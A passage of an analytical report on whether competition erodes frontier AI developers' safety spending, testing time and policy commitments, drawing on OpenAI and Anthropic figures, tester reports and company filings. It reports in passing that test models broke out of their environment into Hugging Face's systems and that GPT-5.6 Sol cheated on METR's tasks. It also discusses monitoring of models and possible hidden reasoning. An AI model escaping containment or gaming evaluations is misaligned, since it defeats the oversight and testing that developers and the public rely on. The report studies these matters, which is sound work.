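
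Mistakes may also be harder to repair in AI. Another team can redo a protein structure for about $120,000, and an inspector can fail a polluting car at its next inspection. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. The $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion that biologists spent on better structures is therefore no guide to how much damage a rushed AI model might do.

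Economists could study all these industries because they could measure quality scores, cars that passed inspection, accidents or deaths. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety that works across developers, and the worst possible accidents haven't happened. Even if a government changed the number of developers for reasons unrelated to safety, researchers would struggle to tell whether the developers' models had become safer.

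## Money, staff and computing power spent on safety

The resources developers put into safety are easier to measure than the safety of their models, but the available figures come from scattered announcements, leaks and recollections, mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardly any two measure the same thing. They suggest that safety effort fell at OpenAI in 2024 and rose at both companies in the second half of 2026. They provide much less evidence about safety's share of total spending.

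### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ten months later, it disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

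The promise was vague. One of the six said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it in full while the share of its total computing power going to safety fell. If a developer's computing power doubles every year and safety gets 5% of the original amount each year, safety's share falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

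If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. But Kahn's six sources also said that managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips, which is hard to reconcile with a serious plan to reach 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous but agreed on the main point, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions.

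The reason for the shortage is less clear. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", which fits the argument that competition crowds out safety. But the team may have gone short partly because its most powerful defender, Sutskever, had fallen from favour. He voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five sources said the shortage became worse after that, while one said it had existed from the start.

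Staff numbers also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August. This is his own estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman later told the New Yorker that people left because his "vibes" didn't fit traditional AI safety.

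Safety researchers who leave one developer may continue the same work at another. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, for example. A fall in OpenAI's safety staff therefore doesn't show that fewer people were working on safety across the industry.

### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by expanding the automated monitoring of its models. The new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

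This 20% figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge, but it applies only to inference, meaning the running of a model, and only where OpenAI monitors it. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it does not mean OpenAI spends 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on safety. If the monitored inference used 30 of every 100 units of computing power, the monitoring would add 6 units, or a little under 6% of the new total. OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing power the system covered.

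OpenAI's monitoring system at first covered training by trial and error and evaluations in which strong models could use tools, as well as all tool use by Astra, the company's most capable model at the time. By November it covered most uses of frontier models inside and outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The total cost of monitoring has therefore probably risen, unless the system has become much cheaper to run.

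Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to monitoring and to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. He did not say how much compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark and also the view that OpenAI was only protecting itself, since no company wants models that hack their way out of tests and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI had long taken less care than even its own interests required. If he is right, the earlier neglect doesn't quite fit the mathematical models, in which a developer cuts safety because it gains by doing so, though a company in a hurry could still misjudge its interests.

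OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems on 7 August. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

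The restriction hurt work on Astra, but it hurt OpenAI as a whole much less because the company could use the chips elsewhere. The figures don't show how much of the freed computing power went to safety, because they are broken down by model rather than by purpose.

### Anthropic's staff moves

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects and delaying its next training run. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The new group includes some of the company's senior technical leaders.

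These staff moves at Anthropic are better evidence of a change in priorities than new hiring would be, because they took people away from developing and running its models. A company that hires 100 safety researchers may also be hiring 500 people for other work.

Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). A hundred people would be a little over 4% of that number. The company had more than doubled in size within months, so the hundred were probably a smaller share of its staff by November 2026. Amodei's figures don't show how many people already worked on safety, so the moves could have doubled that number or increased it by a tenth.

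Safety work includes security as well as alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. This security work protects the public, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors, so the company would have reason to do much of it even if it cared only about beating them.

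The main figures for safety effort are as follows:

| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% over four years | Computing power promised to Superalignment, out of what OpenAI had already secured | OpenAI, in Kahn | Six anonymous sources said the team never came close |
| May 2024 | About 25 people | Superalignment's remaining staff when OpenAI disbanded it | Kahn | None reported |
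| August 2024 | From about 30 people to 16 | OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence | Kokotajlo, in Fortune | None reported |
| August 2026 | About 20% | Cost of monitoring, relative to the inference that OpenAI monitors | OpenAI, in The Next Web | None reported |
| August 2026 | Down 59.2% | Chips assigned to Astra-class models in the week after new restrictions | OpenAI, in The Next Web | None reported |
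| By November 2026 | Dozens of people | First group of technical staff that Anthropic moved to safety and security | Amodei, in Mathur | None reported |
| November 2026 | More than 100 people | Second group that Anthropic is moving | Amodei, in Mathur | None reported |

None of these figures is an amount of money, and none gives safety's share of everything a developer spends.

### Safety's share of a growing total

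A developer has to increase safety spending very quickly just to keep it at a constant share of total spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. If total spending grew as fast as revenue, safety spending had to grow 15-fold to keep its share. Spending and revenue don't always grow at the same rate, so this is only a rough estimate.

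At OpenAI, the share of staff working on long-term safety almost certainly fell in 2024. If Kokotajlo's count is right, the share could have held steady only if OpenAI's total staff had also shrunk by almost half. The changes in the second half of 2026 tended to raise the share. Moving an employee from training models to safety raises it immediately, though later hiring for other work can lower it again. The figures don't show whether these increases have made up for the earlier fall.

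### How fast the need for safety is growing

AI models may also be improving faster, which leaves less time to make each new one safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

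The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is less certain overall and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

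METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It puts AI's contribution at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees who used the newest model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

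The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. However, Epoch AI found that the best public models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. The doubling at Anthropic would come on top of progress that was already faster than in 2022 and 2023.

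If models improve twice as fast, a safety team of fixed size has half as much time for each step in capability. Safety effort would then have to double to keep pace, unless AI speeds up safety research too. With METR's wider range, the team would have between a third and about three-quarters of the original time for each step.

AI probably speeds up safety research too, but perhaps by less than it speeds up capabilities research, because success in safety research is often harder to check. It is easier to see whether a program runs than whether a model would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching. Anthropic is testing a rule that would give safety work a small advantage. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for capabilities research, but its safety teams can use the model as soon as it is cleared for internal use.

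Developers have recently devoted more resources to safety, but their own leaders say the amounts are still not enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer, as The Indian Express reported in *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is an awkward one for an executive to express about his own company.

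### What counts as safety work

Companies have a lot of freedom in what they count as safety work. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure (quoted in Willison, 2026). He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, but anyone who accepts the argument could count part of the cost of a more capable model as safety spending.

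Suppose a developer spends 5% of its budget on alignment, 15% on a model that finds and repairs security flaws, and 80% on everything else. It could truthfully report spending either 5% or 20% on safety, depending on whether it counts the security model. It could also switch from one figure to the other without reassigning any staff or computing power. A common definition, applied by an outside auditor, would solve most of this problem.

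METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That report was about capability, but figures on safety effort deserve the same caution, because an auditor might find similar discrepancies in them.

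Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this makes the findings harder to verify. He said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, concerns that would matter much less to a company without rivals.

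All frontier developers face competition, so even complete and accurate figures couldn't show what any of them would have spent on safety with less of it.

### Does commercial success pay for safety?

Developers can argue that competition funds safety research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Studying the most capable models takes access to them, expensive chips and highly paid researchers. A company that sells those models already has the access and can pay for the chips and researchers. Anthropic could move more than 100 technical staff to safety because it already employed them. It also raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, WPXI reported.

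Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a successful developer can also drive a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Competition could plausibly increase safety effort this way, but he does not say how many practices have spread or what they cost. He also acknowledges that the approach works better for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

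Higher revenue doesn't automatically lead to more safety spending. In 2024, when the revenue of frontier companies more than tripled, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and, by Kokotajlo's count, lost nearly half its staff working on long-term safety. A post on OpenAI's global affairs site describes the company's growth as a cycle in which a larger business supports "greater investment in compute and research". Some of that research may be on safety, but the same money also funds the more capable models that make safety research necessary. At Anthropic, revenue grew very rapidly in the same year that models began improving twice as fast.

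Developers need income to pay for safety research, but this is an argument for commercial success more than for competition. Rivals force a developer to cut prices and spend more on staying ahead. With fewer rivals, it might earn more from each customer and have more money left for safety. But it might also attract less investment, or feel less need to spend on safety at all.

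## Testing time and published safety reports

Developers publish little about what they spend on safety, but outside testers often publish when they received a new model. This makes testing time one of the few kinds of safety effort that outsiders can compare between releases. Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI gave testers months with its models. Since then, most of the known testing periods at OpenAI and Anthropic have lasted between a few days and three weeks. Competition is one of several possible causes of the drop.

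### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but only days with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted one current tester as saying, "It's reckless". The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI.

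They also complained about which models OpenAI tested, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous its models could become if somebody trained them further, for example to help make biological weapons, but it had done so only with older and weaker models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished.

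OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

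The sources were anonymous, but people who test models know how long they had, though they may know less about why OpenAI chose the schedule. GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline, because it remained the top model for a long time, which suggests that OpenAI faced less pressure from rivals while testing it. That fits the argument that competition shortens tests, but OpenAI was also a smaller company then, with far fewer models to test.

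### Testing periods from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so individual entries may be wrong. The main testers are METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. SecureBio tests for biological risks.

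| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruiting began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
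| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
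| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The largest drop in testing time came between GPT-4o and o1-preview, about half a year before the Financial Times report. This may be partly because the testers changed. The testers OpenAI recruited saw several versions of GPT-4o over months of development, whereas METR ran its own tests on a model that was nearly ready.

Comparing the same tester's time with the same developer's models avoids this problem and shows no steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. But the US government's testing centre had one week for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic didn't reduce testing time for every tester.

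METR had access to o3 for at least 15 days, although the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with the model. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have given some testers much more time than others.

With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build the software to run them or repeat the ones that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Since September 2024, GPT-5 is the only model that may have met that standard, and only if METR kept its access until the day of release.

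There is less evidence about later models. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed that GPT-5.6 had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with human testers, large-scale automated tests and a preview for trusted partners. It didn't say how many days the outside testers had, so "extensive" may refer to the amount of testing rather than the time allowed for it.

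### What testers could not check

Even two weeks of access can leave very little time to test the final model. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November.

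METR also relied on claims from OpenAI that it did not verify, such as that training hadn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR still judged the model low-risk, mainly because the model was a small step beyond GPT-5, which METR had tested more thoroughly.

Outside testers got deeper access even when they didn't get more time. With GPT-5, METR could have another model review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before answering, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about training. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls this a big step forward. In June 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI (METR, 2026).

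METR couldn't measure what GPT-5.6 Sol was capable of, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't trust any of these figures, and it relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others.

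Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. More time would have helped with that problem. But researchers also told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, and running the same tests for longer wouldn't fix that.

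Longer tests of a finished model also wouldn't catch dangers that arise earlier. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to watch models during training and internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period before a company can use a new model for its own work.

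Testers also depend on the companies they examine. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI checked only for secrets and that no conclusion changed. METR takes no payment for such work, but it needs access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies provide this access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

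### Testers inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will have six people working at OpenAI for four months, longer than any testing period since GPT-4. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and choose its own priorities within agreed limits.

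The access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

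This partly supports the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI promised to copy a rival's practice, then adopted a weaker version. OpenAI also faced pressures besides the rival's example. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack.

### Late and missing system cards

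A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model to explain how it tested the model and what it found. In 2025, three well-known models came out without one:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released it in March and published a card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.
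- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released it in April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- **Grok 4.** xAI launched it in July and published a card in August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

A late card means that people start using a model before they can judge its tests, though it doesn't prove that the developer did less testing. Competition could cause such delays, because developers earn money from releasing a model but not from publishing its report. OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, which was that a less capable model needs less reporting.

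By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing system cards that gave dates or durations for some outside tests, including tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reports on open-weight models are often much weaker. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that their safety sections frequently warn of possible harmful content but do not explain how anyone tested the model. How much a card covers depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is.

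### Two indices of company practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to limit the risks of AI, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used 37 indicators based on public documents and a survey of the companies. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

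eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the two areas closest to testing and publication, no company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, while three companies got a B- or better for sharing information and the other six got a D+ or worse.

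The leaders' grades have risen since the first edition. Anthropic got a C then, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI's grade has fallen since December 2025, when it shared the top grade of C+ with Anthropic, according to a Los Angeles Times article on Magzter. But OpenAI missed another C+ by only 0.02 points, so its score may have changed very little.

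These grades are expert judgements of how good a company's practices are, and they don't measure what caused those practices. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, blames a race to the bottom for the poor results. The July edition gives that view some support, because it found that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause and that some of them cited competitors.

The other index covers openness, which is only partly about safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and latest edition, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, details that a rival could use.

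Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and new indicators that are harder to compare. The averages therefore cover different companies and indicators. The added companies can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, though the new indicators might. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Companies that sell to other businesses are considerably more open, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, perhaps because their customers ask more questions.

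### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI attributes its shorter testing times to automation, which is plausible for tests that already exist. A developer can run thousands of questions in one night that once took people weeks. Automation helps less when testers have to invent a new test or decide whether a model cheated. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had a model search 385 runs for cheating. The model flagged 27, but people who checked those runs by hand found cheating in only 14.

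Shorter tests can also coincide with better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For some harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

**Smaller and more frequent updates** could shorten each test without reducing total testing time. A developer that releases one model a year after 24 weeks of testing does as much testing as one that releases eight models after three weeks each. If this explains the shorter tests, larger updates should get longer ones. GPT-5 got more time than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered a small update. But o1-preview was a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, and METR had it for only six days.

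**Testing may continue after release.** The testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o kept working for about six weeks after its launch. METR has also begun to examine companies over fixed periods. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside four developers during one month, whether or not they were releasing anything. However, developers seldom publish results after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 87% of the social-impact tests that developers reported on their own models came out at release and 13% afterwards.

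### Comparing releases with and without a recent rival

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If automation shortens tests, they should get shorter over time whatever rivals do. If smaller updates are the reason, test length should depend on how much each model changes from the last one. If competition is the reason, tests should be shorter when a rival has just launched a strong model, even for updates of the same size.

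Researchers could check this by recording how many working days a tester had for each release and whether a rival had launched a comparable model in the previous month. They would have to compare releases with the same developer and tester. No known study has done this, and the dozen testing periods in the table are too few and too varied to settle the question. One case goes against the competitive explanation. METR received GPT-5 the day after xAI launched Grok 4, and OpenAI still waited four weeks to release GPT-5.

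Finding quiet periods for the comparison would be hard because the lead changes so often. Developers can also hurry because they expect a rival's launch. AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That release can't have caused a late start, but Anthropic may have expected it. A better measure would be how much a developer shortens a scheduled test when a rival releases a model first. Measuring this would require the companies' internal schedules, which they don't publish.

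## Company policies and filings that refer to rivals

Developers do not publish the schedules that would show how a rival's launch affects their testing. But most publish a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Several of these policies let the developer lower its safeguards, or continue work it would otherwise stop, in response to a rival's actions. Anthropic has also had to tell investors how its safety measures could affect its competitive position.

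### Promises that depend on rivals

The oldest such clause is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough.

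The Charter tells OpenAI what to do about a careful rival. Later clauses mostly deal with careless ones. They appear in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework:

| Policy | Condition | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (September 2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is near | Loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments |
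| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Decline to adopt some of the measures itself |
| Meta (February 2025) | The same harm is already possible without Meta's model | Place the model below the highest risk level, because it doesn't "uniquely enable" the harm |
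| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | Adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor | Continue where the earlier policy required a pause |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before using it, OpenAI has to confirm that the danger in the world has changed and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above the least careful developer's level. If every developer had the same clause, one reckless release could allow all the others to do the same.

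Anthropic justified its 2024 clause by arguing that, in such a case, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness adds little danger. But suppose each careless developer's model has an independent 10% chance of escaping human control. A second careless developer then raises the chance that at least one model escapes from 10% to 19%, and a third raises it to 27%.

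Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went further than the earlier exceptions. The first version committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

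Anthropic would seldom have had such a lead by the public record, since the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. But a developer's lead can be longer in private. According to Tech Trenches, a software blog highly critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model.

### What the clauses are evidence of

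A company has little reason to write an exception that applies when rivals are careless unless it thinks they could make its own promise hard to keep. The clauses are therefore good evidence that the companies expected competitive pressure. They also show what kind, because each clause gives a rival's behaviour as the reason for doing less.

Policy clauses that refer to rivals are weaker evidence that safety effort has fallen, because a company can write an exception and never use it. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI uses it. Google DeepMind's wording is looser, because it makes adoption of the safety measures depend on what other developers do but doesn't say how many have to fall short, or by how much.

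Version 3.0 is stronger evidence because it changed the promise itself. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause, some of them citing competitors, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone. But a developer can weaken its promise and still put more effort into safety. Nine months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic delayed a training run and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

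The main defence of these clauses is that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could make the world less safe. On this view, if the most careful developer stopped and the others continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research, and some of its influence over industry practice and law.

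The defence assumes that the developer that keeps going is more careful than the one that would replace it, which every developer can believe about itself. It also assumes that one developer's pause achieves little, whereas in Gan's model it achieved 27% of what a common rule would have. But the developers in that model are all equally careful, so it can't show how much would be lost if the most careful one fell behind.

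Conditional promises can also help developers cooperate, because if each promises to be careful as long as the others are, none has to fear being the only one to hold back. That works only if they can check one another's behaviour and the condition is realistic. Tech Trenches criticises a June 2026 pledge under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. A condition that covered only the two or three closest rivals would be much easier to meet.

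### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a prospectus that describes the business and its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes about 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors.

The mathematical models assume that safety work slows a developer down, and Anthropic's risk factors support this assumption for some safety work. The company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches, and could reduce its revenue growth. As a recent example, it said it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed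 Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on an earlier, confidential draft of the filing. In that draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It described the returns on safety spending as uncertain. It also said that new models drive its revenue and that a constant flow of overlapping releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

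Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research. It had said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. This is one of the few published figures for the share of a frontier developer's resources that goes to safety. It leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety research's share of the company's total was probably lower.

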